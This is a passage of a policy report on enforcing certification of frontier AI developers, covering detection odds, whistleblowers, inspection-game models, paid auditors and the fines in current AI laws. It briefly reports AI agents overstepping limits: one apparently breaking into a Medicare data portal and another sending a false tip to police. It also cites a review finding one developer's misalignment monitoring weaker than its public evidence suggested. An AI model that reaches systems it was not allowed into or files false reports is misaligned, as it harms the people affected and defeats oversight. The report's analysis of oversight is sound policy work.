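The FAA authorises certain Boeing employees to check compliance on its behalf, and some of them knew about the problems with MCAS. In 2013 one of them agreed to a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it new might increase costs and require more certification work and training. In 2016 another raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, which later contributed to both crashes, but did not tell the FAA. In a company survey that year, 39 percent of the authorised employees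 who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. The FAA grounded the model three days after the second crash. The audits had failed to find the missing information, and investigators found it only because of the crashes.

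The Department of Justice's *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy* (2021) reports that Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay just over $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Airlines would receive $1.77 billion and the crash victims' families $500 million, leaving a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, or 9.7 percent of the total. Boeing would have owed much of the compensation anyway, since airlines could claim for aircraft they could not fly. The criminal penalty was less than half of what the hypothetical AI developer would gain by skipping a single review.

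Boeing admitted misconduct but did not plead guilty. WUSF (2021) explains that a conviction could have cost the company its government contracts. In 2024 the Department of Justice found that Boeing had broken the agreement, but the two sides reached another the next year. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would avoid prosecution and would pay and invest more than $1.1 billion, including another $445 million for the families. The department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that a court dismissed the charge in November 2025. Prosecutors also charged one of the technical pilots, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

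### How quickly outsiders learned of problems in 2026

An AI developer can also discover a problem long before anyone else hears of it. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

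*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) and *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, 2026) report that in July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect the problem and tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

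Both companies eventually disclosed these incidents, which were unintended and were not certification violations. A developer breaking a rule on purpose would try to avoid disclosure. Delays of two or three months would still be serious under certification. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion race, the regulator had only three months to stop an unapproved model before its developer secured the advantage.

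California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 15 days start at discovery, so a company that takes two months to notice an incident can still report it on time. The law also defines critical incidents narrowly, so a spam tip would probably not count. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that under the law, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions but can check their claims. They conclude that California will need stronger outside assessment and fuller information about serious incidents.

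A regulator can learn from an incident report that a safeguard failed, and sometimes that a developer was using an unapproved model. But the report arrives only after something has gone wrong. A false test result may never cause a visible incident, or may cause one only when the model does the harm the test should have predicted.

Outside reviewers can find weaknesses earlier if the developer gives them confidential evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims it did not intend. METR's best guess in October was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards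 or alignment training.

METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review is good evidence that confidential access improves an assessment of a cooperative developer. Because Anthropic chose to show METR those examples, the review is much weaker evidence of what METR could find at a developer that wanted to deceive it.

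### Whistleblowers

Employees know things that an auditor may never think to ask about. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. No group exposed most of the frauds, but employees exposed 17 percent, more than the professionals whose job was to look. Industry regulators and the media each exposed 13 percent, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, 7 percent.

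In 82 percent of the cases in which the whistleblower's name was known, the employee said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities as a result. Money seems to persuade some people to report anyway. In health care, whistleblowers can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, and employees there revealed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Other differences between the industries may explain some of that gap. The SEC now pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases, and *Certified Safe* puts its awards in 2021 alone at more than $500 million. Brundage and colleagues include similar bounties in AAL-4 for people who reveal hidden computing.

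Even with all these people watching, most corporate fraud probably stays hidden. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of frauds are detected in normal times. They studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, an auditing firm that collapsed in 2002. These companies had to find new auditors, and investors and journalists examined them unusually closely. The economists based their estimate on how much fraud came to light at these companies compared with others.

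If the same share applied to certification, and the regulator could prove and punish every violation that was discovered, the penalty for skipping a $500 million review would have to exceed $1.5 billion. Financial fraud is an imperfect guide, because public companies have had compulsory audits and accounting standards for decades, while AI developers have neither for safety, which would tend to make detection harder. On the other hand, a regulator can watch six developers much more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of companies.

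Whistleblowing works best against violations that many people have to know about. Suppose each employee who knows of a violation has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that somebody reports it is about 5 percent if five people know and about 39 percent if 50 know. A small testing team could falsify a result without telling many colleagues, but an unapproved model is valuable mainly if a large research team uses it. Reports from that team are the regulator's best chance of learning about the model, because use of an unapproved model is the violation that audits are least likely to find.

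The estimate rests on the optimistic assumption that people decide independently whether to report. At Volkswagen and Boeing, colleagues who knew about the problem mostly stayed silent together, and Volkswagen's employee spoke only when the regulators already had the emissions data. Staff may also not know that a model lacks approval. A regulator could help by publishing a list of approved models and uses that engineers can check.

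Legal protection for AI staff who report violations is patchy. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn" the public about dangers. SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids large frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would usually exclude an engineer who notices colleagues using an unapproved model.

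California's general whistleblower law is broader and protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. At present it would not help this engineer much, because using an unapproved model breaks no law. A certification statute would make such use illegal, so California's existing law would protect employees who reported it even if the statute had no whistleblower provisions. The European Union's whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report AI security flaws, violations of federal law or serious dangers to public safety.

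## Whether inspectors have reason to look hard

So far, this report has treated p, the chance that the regulator punishes a violation, as a number that a government could set. In practice, p depends on how hard inspectors look. Inspectors have to consider their budgets and careers, and some also have clients to consider. An inspector who has found nothing for years may also start to doubt that the work is worthwhile.

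### The inspection game

Economists study this problem with a model called the inspection game, which they have also applied to arms control, tax audits and fare-dodging. A developer decides whether to violate a rule and an inspector decides whether to inspect, each without knowing what the other will do. Inspecting costs the inspector c. If the developer has violated the rule, an inspection finds and proves the violation with probability d, and the inspector then receives a benefit B, such as a bounty, a promotion or the satisfaction of having protected the public. As before, the developer gains G from the violation and loses F if the inspector catches it.

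If the developer always complied, the inspector would save money by not inspecting. The developer would then start violating, the inspector would resume inspections, and the developer would comply again. The game therefore has only one equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, and both sides act unpredictably in it.

Suppose the inspector inspects a share i of the time. A violator expects to lose i × d × F. If this is less than G, the developer always violates, and if it is more, the developer never does. The developer is willing to do either only when

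i × d × F = G, so i = G/(dF)

Now suppose the developer violates a share v of the time. An inspection brings the inspector v × d × B on average and costs c, so the inspector is willing either to inspect or to stay away only when

v × d × B = c, so v = c/(dB)

Both formulas apply as long as they give rates below 100 percent.

For the hypothetical developer, G is $500 million and the penalty is $2 billion. An inspection costs $5 million and detects a violation, if there is one, half the time. Each detection is worth $50 million to the inspector. Under these assumptions, the inspector checks 50 percent of reviews and the developer violates in 20 percent of all reviews. The first row below shows this case, and each later row changes one number from it.

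| Change | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% |
| Penalty doubles to $4 billion | 25% | 20% |
| Developer's gain rises to $750 million | 75% | 20% |
| Inspector's benefit doubles to $100 million | 50% | 10% |
| Inspection cost halves to $2.5 million | 50% | 10% |
| Inspections always succeed | 25% | 10% |

The second row is surprising because doubling the penalty leaves the violation rate unchanged. Tsebelis (1989) explains why in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*. A higher penalty reduces violations at first, but inspectors then find fewer violations and inspect less, until violating is as attractive as it was before. Becker recommended replacing inspections with penalties to save money. In this model, higher penalties lead to fewer inspections even if nobody intends that.

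Tsebelis argues that economists wrongly treat the chance of being caught as fixed, like the chance of rain. The police may patrol less once drivers slow down, and he expects agencies that regulate industries to behave the same way. He concludes that a government that wants fewer violations should change the inspectors' incentives instead of the offenders'.

In the example, the inspector values a success at $50 million, but a skipped review causes an expected $2 billion in harm. If the inspector valued preventing that harm as much as the public does, the violation rate would fall from 20 percent to 0.5 percent.

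An inspector with too little to gain will never inspect, so the developer will always violate, whatever the penalty. If a successful inspection were worth only $8 million to the inspector, even inspecting a developer that was certain to be cheating would bring in only $4 million on average, less than the inspection costs. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, proves the same result for companies that can choose among several levels of spending on compliance.

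### When higher penalties still help

The paradox depends on the regulator being free to relax when violations become rare. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, show that the paradox disappears if the regulator moves first. Suppose developers believe the regulator's announcement that it will inspect 51 percent of reviews. Violating now loses money on average, so developers always comply. The regulator spends $2.55 million per review instead of $2.5 million, and the extra $50,000 eliminates a 20 percent violation rate. Raising the penalty to $4 billion would let the regulator achieve the same result by inspecting 26 percent of reviews.

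Such a promise would be hard to keep, because the regulator would have to go on inspecting developers it expected to be compliant, and a legislature looking for savings might cut the budget of an agency that never found violations. A statute could make the promise more believable by fixing a minimum inspection rate and funding it with a levy on developers. Permanent inspection teams would have a similar effect, because developers would notice if the teams left.

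Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also show that the paradox holds only for fairly small changes in the penalty. Suppose an understaffed regulator can inspect at most 30 percent of reviews. With a $2 billion penalty, deterrence requires inspecting 50 percent, so the developer violates every time. With a $4 billion penalty, it requires only 25 percent, and the violation rate falls from 100 percent to 20 percent. Further increases would not change that rate. An understaffed regulator therefore has good reason to ask for higher penalties, but a regulator with more inspectors than it needs may respond to them by inspecting less.

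Experiments suggest that the paradox is real but weaker than the theory predicts. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, had 196 people play a game in which some could steal money from each other and others could pay to catch them. Harsher punishment led to fewer inspections, as Tsebelis predicted, but it also reduced theft. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, raised the inspectors' rewards instead, using 200 more people. Theft fell, as the theory predicts, but inspections increased, whereas the theory predicts no change. Laboratory participants have less practice at this than a company's lawyers, and the 2009 study found that they learned slowly. A higher AI penalty would most likely weaken inspection enough to cancel part of the added deterrence, but not all of it.

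Committing to an inspection rate can also backfire if the wrong body makes the commitment. Suppose the inspector cares only about the $50 million it receives for each violation it catches. If it announced a 51 percent inspection rate, the developer would comply, and the inspector would catch nobody and lose $2.55 million per review. If it announced 49 percent, the developer would violate every time and the inspector would make $9.8 million per review. Andreozzi (2004), in *Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, reaches a similar conclusion: when the inspector commits first, giving it stronger incentives to enforce the law increases violations.

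*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models audits of whether companies remove people's data from trained AI models on request. The paper's auditor cares about compliance and about its income from fines, minus the cost of audits. By its own standards, it always does better if it announces how intensively it will inspect. But if it gives enough weight to the money, it announces a lower intensity than it would have chosen in secret, and companies delete data less thoroughly. This is a reason for a legislature to set the minimum inspection rate and for the fines to go to the treasury.

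Leshem and Tabbach's *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* examines cases in which enforcement can still remedy the harm. In such cases, a regulator may gain by waiting to see how much non-compliance there is before deciding how to enforce. Waiting could work for minor breaches, such as late paperwork, but it is a poor way to handle an unreviewed frontier model, because the harm may be irreversible.

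### Paying private regulators

Governments could hand much of the inspection work to private firms. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the safety outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to buy one of these regulators' services. (Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the customers.) Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better inspection methods, but that depends on what the regulators are paid for.

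Bova and colleagues use an extended version of the race model to compare two ways for a government to pay private regulators. A careful regulator spends one unit more than a careless one, on better tools and staff, and catches an unsafe developer 60 percent of the time, while a careless regulator catches nobody. Developers can see which kind they face before they decide whether to act safely. The government can't, so it has to base payment on results.

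Under "bounty incentives", the government pays a regulator 1.2 units for catching an unsafe developer and nothing otherwise. Under "vigilant incentives", it pays every regulator 1.2 units but takes the money back from any that miss an unsafe developer. The regulator's average profit depends on how developers behave.

| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant, careful regulator | Vigilant, careless regulator |
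|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

A regulator paid by bounty earns money only when it catches violators, so a careful one that deters them pays for experts and earns nothing. It then learns to copy its careless rivals, and developers go back to being unsafe. In the simulations, almost no regulator on bounties kept investing in experts. With vigilant incentives, a regulator keeps its payment if it deters violations but loses it as soon as developers take advantage of its carelessness, so many regulators stayed careful.

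The payment has to exceed the extra cost of being careful, which is one unit here. It would have to be higher if careless regulators sometimes caught unsafe developers by luck. If they caught half, for example, the minimum would rise to 1.33.

Vigilant incentives can also fail to keep regulators careful. When developers are always safe, a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2, so regulators become careless until some developers exploit their carelessness. When developers are always unsafe, even careful regulators miss so many violations that they usually lose their payment, so being careful is no longer profitable.

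Bounties look better in the inspection game, where doubling the inspector's benefit halved the violation rate. The results differ because developers in the inspection game must decide whether to comply without knowing if an inspector will come, whereas developers in the model of Bova and colleagues can see in advance how good the regulator is. A real developer would probably know how many specialists a certifier employed but not which results it planned to recheck. Bounties might therefore encourage surprise checks, but they are a poor way to fund the specialists who carry them out. Whistleblower rewards largely avoid this problem because an employee who already knows about a violation does not have to invest in finding it.

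Bova and colleagues find that a detection rate of about 0.6 works best in their model. With a lower rate, developers take risks that leave them all worse off. With a much higher rate, developers become cautious even where speed is worth the risk in the model. Bova and colleagues assume that the regulator punishes a developer by slowing it to half the speed of a safe one, and that the punished developer may still win the race. They also assume that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. When they add large harms to outsiders, excessive caution is no longer an important concern and higher detection rates become justifiable.

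A detection rate of 0.6 is therefore not an estimate of the rate a regulator of frontier AI would need. A 60 percent chance of punishment would deter the hypothetical developer at any penalty above $833 million if the regulator could fine it and there were no race, but it might be far too low if one model could decide the race.

The hardest requirement of vigilant incentives is that the government must discover violations its private regulators missed. It could recheck a sample of their work, but it would still need its own experts. Bova and colleagues also tested a government regulator that did the whole job itself with the same detection rate. It deterred unsafe behaviour throughout the dilemma zone, where private regulators did so only some of the time. But they assumed this regulator would never become careless, and the inspection game gives reasons to doubt that.

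### When developers choose their certifier

The model also omits collusion between developers and certifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that such collusion is a serious danger in current American proposals, because developers would typically choose and pay the independent verification organisations that certify them. A certifier that rejects a client's AI model may lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

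Connecticut has gone furthest with this arrangement. An AI law it enacted in spring 2026 creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. California's SB 813, which failed, would have given a safe harbour to developers that met the standards of a state-accredited private body. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit them. Virginia has only ordered a study.

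When there are several certifiers, a developer rejected by one can apply to another. Suppose each of five certifiers has an 80 percent chance of rejecting an unsafe model, and their judgments are independent. A developer that could try all five and conceal the rejections would have a 67 percent chance of getting a certificate, even if every certifier was honest. Requiring certifiers to report each application and rejection to the regulator would make this much harder.

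Certifiers may also be too lenient on purpose. A certifier with ten equally profitable clients loses a tenth of its business if it rejects one client's model and the client leaves. If it approves the model dishonestly and the regulator finds out, it loses its licence and all ten clients. Honesty is therefore more profitable when the chance of exposure is above 10 percent. With two clients the chance has to be above 50 percent, and with only one client honesty is never more profitable, because rejecting the model loses the certifier as much business as being caught would.

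Certifiers' dependence on their clients is a particular problem for frontier AI because there are so few developers. If five certifiers divided six developers among themselves, four would have only one client each. Certifiers could reduce this dependence by also certifying smaller AI companies, and the regulator could fine a dishonest certifier as well as withdraw its licence. Competition is more dangerous here than Hadfield and Clark's proposal might suggest, because a certifier can win clients by being lenient as well as by doing good work.

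AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer loses its own money if it overlooks a danger and an accident follows, so it has a reason to look carefully, much like a private regulator under vigilant incentives. But its losses are capped at the policy limit, so it would ignore any harm beyond that, just as a judgment-proof developer would. It would also have little reason to care about violations unlikely to lead to a claim.

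### The Gujarat experiment

Pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat provides strong evidence that it matters who pays the auditor. From 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for an inaccurate report.

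Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the measurements would have cost. The regulator therefore paid little attention to the reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. They chose about half of the plants at random (3ie, a research funder that supported the work, gives the number as 233) and made four changes for them:

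- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technical agencies repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the repeated readings matched their own.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers also repeated a sample of readings at these plants. In 29 percent of cases, the auditor had falsely reported that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

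The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80 percent, or 23 percentage points. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants under the new system, so the improvement came from the incentives and not merely from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

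The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Separate, non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. An AI regulator would be taking a risk if it copied only the cheapest change, such as random assignment, and expected the same result.

Frontier AI developers could afford the whole package. Six audits at $5 million each would cost $30 million a year, which a levy could cover. The regulator would have to recheck more often than in Gujarat, however, because a certifier with one AI developer as its client might falsify a single result, and a 20 percent recheck would usually miss it. With so few developers, the regulator could recheck part of every audit.

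Other differences between pollution audits and AI certification matter more. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions with standard instruments, but AI certifiers still disagree about how to measure many dangers, so a mismatch between two tests may not prove that anyone lied. Random assignment also requires several qualified auditors with no ties to the developer. An auditor who hopes to work for that developer may go easy on it even if someone else pays the fee.

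### Staff and expertise

Each of these arrangements needs a public body that can recognise a bad inspection. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the European Union's unit for evaluating frontier models had 36 people when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. With no other work, the unit could assign six people to each of six developers. Anthropic alone is moving nearly three times as many technical employees to alignment and related projects as the unit has staff.

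The EU does not require certification before release, so the unit has a smaller job than a certifier would. Suppose the unit did have to certify models, and each thorough inspection took 12 people three months. It could carry out 12 inspections a year. If six developers each released four models a year, half the models would get no thorough inspection, and nobody would be left to check whether developers kept their safeguards after release.

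The United States has a similar shortage. CAISI's $15 million budget is 5 percent of the earlier cost estimate for permanent inspection teams at six developers. Finding staff may take longer than finding money, because regulators have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the developers.

Understaffing increases violations in the inspection game because inexperienced inspectors take longer, which raises the cost c, and miss more, which lowers the success rate d. If an inspection cost $10 million instead of $5 million and succeeded 25 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, the violation rate in the original example would rise from 20 percent to 80 percent. The inspector would also have to inspect every review just to make the developer indifferent between complying and cheating.

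Hadfield and Clark call governments' lack of expertise a "technical deficit" and doubt that the public sector will build the inspection tools that AI requires. Private regulators could supply many of these tools, and a government might need fewer experts to audit those regulators than to examine every model itself. But it would need some experts from the start to decide which private regulators to license. Gujarat's regulator, which was responsible for about 20,000 plants, relied on outside technical agencies for the repeat measurements. An AI regulator could do the same only if it found agencies that did not also work for the developers.

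Regulators must also be willing to punish the violations they find. Lin and colleagues note that only 1.3 percent of European data protection investigations between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Some authorities issued only a reprimand even after confirming a violation. Many of the other investigations may have found nothing wrong, so a company that had broken the rules probably faced a higher risk than 1.3 percent. If an AI developer faced only a 1.3 percent risk of a fine, the penalty for skipping a $500 million review would have to exceed $38 billion to deter it, almost twice the $20 billion that courts could collect in the earlier example.

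## What penalties exist and how they compare with the gain

No frontier AI law now in force would allow a fine of $38 billion against the hypothetical developer. The European Union's AI Act has the highest maximum, which is $1.5 billion for a company that earns $50 billion a year. California and New York allow fines of a few million dollars at most. A regulator may have a stronger threat if it can also take a model off the market, have it deleted, or prosecute the people responsible.

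### Fines in current laws and bills

The AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is more. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, and must have done one of four things:

- broken the Act's rules for general-purpose models
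- ignored a request for documents or information, or given an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- failed to carry out a measure that the Commission requested, such as reducing a risk or withdrawing a model
- refused to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

A $1.5 billion fine is a strong threat against refusing access, because the Commission knows at once when a developer refuses. The threat is weaker against false test results, because the Commission first has to discover that they are false. Having the same maximum fine for both also matters. If refusing access cost at most $500 million and a proven violation cost $1.5 billion, a developer hiding a violation would refuse access and save $1 billion.

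California's SB 53 has a much lower maximum of $1 million per violation. *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (Counsel Stack, 2026) applies the penalty to large frontier developers that fail to publish or submit a required document, make a forbidden statement, fail to report an incident, or break their own safety framework. The duty to follow the framework is the closest to a certification rule, but the developer writes the framework and can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

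The maximum penalty, $1 million, is also tiny compared with the harm the law is meant to prevent. The statute, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage, which is over a thousand times the maximum penalty, or to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*, 2026). The penalty clause covers the same four kinds of breach as California's law (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*).

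Legislators in both states had considered larger penalties. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records amendments that cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million. An older version of the New York law, still shown in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* traces the reduction to a bill from January 2026, which also set a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file disclosures. The cuts make little difference to the hypothetical developer, since even $30 million is 6 percent of its $500 million gain.

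Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. For a fine alone to deter the hypothetical developer, Illinois would have to set it at more than 500 times California's maximum.

Two bills in Congress would impose daily penalties. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The maximum penalties would be $2 million a day for lacking the required kill switch and $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that would set enforceable standards,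 with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, 2026).

### How likely punishment would have to be

A fine deters the hypothetical developer only if the chance of punishment exceeds $500 million divided by the fine. The table assumes a single 45-day violation, the maximum penalty, and daily fines for the whole period.

| Law or bill | Duty | Maximum fine | Chance of punishment needed |
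|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Follow the rules for general-purpose models and cooperate with the Commission | $1.5 billion | More than 33% |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Obey a shutdown order | $900 million | More than 56% |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Have a kill switch | $90 million | Cannot deter |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Meet federal standards | $11.25 million | Cannot deter |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish, report truthfully and follow own framework | $1 million, then $3 million | Cannot deter |
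| California SB 53 | Publish, report truthfully and follow own framework | $1 million | Cannot deter |

Where the table has "cannot deter", the fine is smaller than the gain, so the developer would profit from the violation even if it were certain to be fined. The EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of annual turnover, is larger than the gain but equals only about 11 days' revenue. If the regulator punished one violation in ten, the fine would have to be 10 percent of turnover to deter violations.

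The EU already allows fines that large in other fields. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the AI Act's 3 percent with 4 percent under the EU's data-protection law and 6 percent under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. Maximums of 4 and 6 percent would lower the necessary chance of punishment to 25 and 17 percent, respectively. EU competition law allows fines of up to 10 percent.

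The 56 percent figure for shutdown orders is too low in one respect, because the fines start only after the government issues an order. If the order came on the 31st day, 15 days of fines would cost the developer at most $300 million. But the developer would then know it had been caught. Each further day would earn it about $11 million and cost it $20 million, so it would obey. Daily fines are therefore better at ending violations the government has found than at deterring those it might never find.

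Fixed fines also deter less as developers grow. If the daily gain rises in proportion to revenue, it passes $20 million once a developer earns about $91 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026. A fine set as a percentage of revenue avoids this problem, and so would a daily fine that rose each week.

How a court counts violations can matter as much as the fine for each one. The Schatz–Warner fine would exceed $500 million if a developer committed 45 separate violations at once and each lasted 45 days. Under SB 53, a prosecutor would need more than 500 violations to exceed that amount. A certification statute could make each day of unapproved use, or each unapproved copy of a model, a separate violation, though a court might object if the total looked out of proportion to what the developer had done.

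### Why the real penalty may be higher or lower

None of the EU and state laws in the table requires approval before release, so a developer could skip a certification review without breaking them. The percentages show how well the same fines would work if a certification statute adopted them. They also assume the maximum fine, which regulators may rarely impose. When setting a fine, the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and any commitments the developer made under a code of practice. If it chose 1 percent of turnover, the fine would be $500 million, which would only cancel the gain even if the developer were certain to be punished.

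Because the limit on the EU fine depends on turnover in the "preceding financial year", the fine can be considerably weaker for a company that is growing fast. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was about twelve times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. If the hypothetical developer had earned $10 billion in the relevant year instead of $50 billion, the Commission could fine it at most $300 million. In competition cases, the limit depends on turnover in the year before the decision. If the same is true under the AI Act, a slow investigation of a growing company would raise the limit.

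A developer that sells nothing risks even less, because the penalty depends on turnover, which is a poor guide to the gain from internal deployment. The €15 million alternative applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, including one that has raised billions from investors and uses its models only for research.

A punished developer may also face lawsuits, lose customers and wait longer for its next approval, which can make the total penalty, F, much larger than the fine. Volkswagen's emissions scandal cost it several times as much as the $4.3 billion it paid in American penalties. If such losses came to $1 billion for the hypothetical developer, the EU's maximum fine would deter it at a 20 percent chance of punishment instead of 33 percent. Delay makes a fine less of a deterrent. At the 15 percent discount rate from the earlier example, a $1.5 billion fine paid in three years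 is worth $986 million today, so the chance of punishment needed for the fine alone to deter the developer rises to 51 percent.

No fine in the table would be large enough to deter evasion in a race that one model could decide, where raising the chance of winning by one percentage point was worth $10 billion to the developer.

### Taking away the model or the market

Regulators can also withdraw permission to sell. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model among the Commission's powers. The equivalent in a certification regime would be suspending or revoking the certificate.

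For the hypothetical developer, the new model is worth about $11 million a day after the cost of serving customers. A 45-day suspension would take back roughly what the developer gained by releasing the model 45 days early, but this would cancel the expected gain only if punishment were certain. At a 25 percent chance of punishment, the suspension would have to last about six months. The developer might well have replaced the model by then, so the regulator would also have to withhold approval from its successors.

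Suspending every model the developer sells would be far more severe. If the developer keeps 40 percent of its revenue after the cost of serving customers, as in the earlier example, it would lose about $55 million a day. A nine-day suspension would cancel the gain if punishment were certain, but it would take 91 days if the chance of punishment were 10 percent. The developer would also still owe rent on its data centres. But the suspension would cut off every hospital, bank and government office that used its models.

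Exclusion from one market falls between these two. Suppose the EU provides a fifth of the developer's revenue, at the same margin. Six months of exclusion would then cost the developer about $2 billion, more than the maximum fine. The value of the market also limits what the EU can demand, because a foreign developer could leave Europe instead of paying. But few companies would give up $4 billion a year to avoid a single fine of $1.5 billion.

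### Taking back profits and destroying the model

A legislature could make violators surrender their profits. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1547*, part of a different New York statute, lets the attorney general recover any gains a company obtained directly or indirectly by breaking that statute's rules. This sanction matches the size of the gain, which a regulator rarely knows in advance. By itself, it can't deter a violator that hopes to escape, because a violator that is caught loses only what it gained. It is more useful when combined with a fine. If the hypothetical developer had to surrender its $500 million and also pay the EU's maximum fine, the chance of punishment needed to deter it would fall from 33 to 25 percent.

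A penalty based on profit still requires someone to calculate the profit. Invoices record sales of an unapproved model, but there is no comparable record of what a developer gains when its research team uses the model to design a successor. A court would have to estimate how much later the successor would have appeared without the unapproved model, and how much that delay would have cost the developer.

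Regulators could also order a developer to delete the model. American law has precedents on a smaller scale. In 2021 a Federal Trade Commission settlement required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the face-recognition models it had built from its users' photographs.

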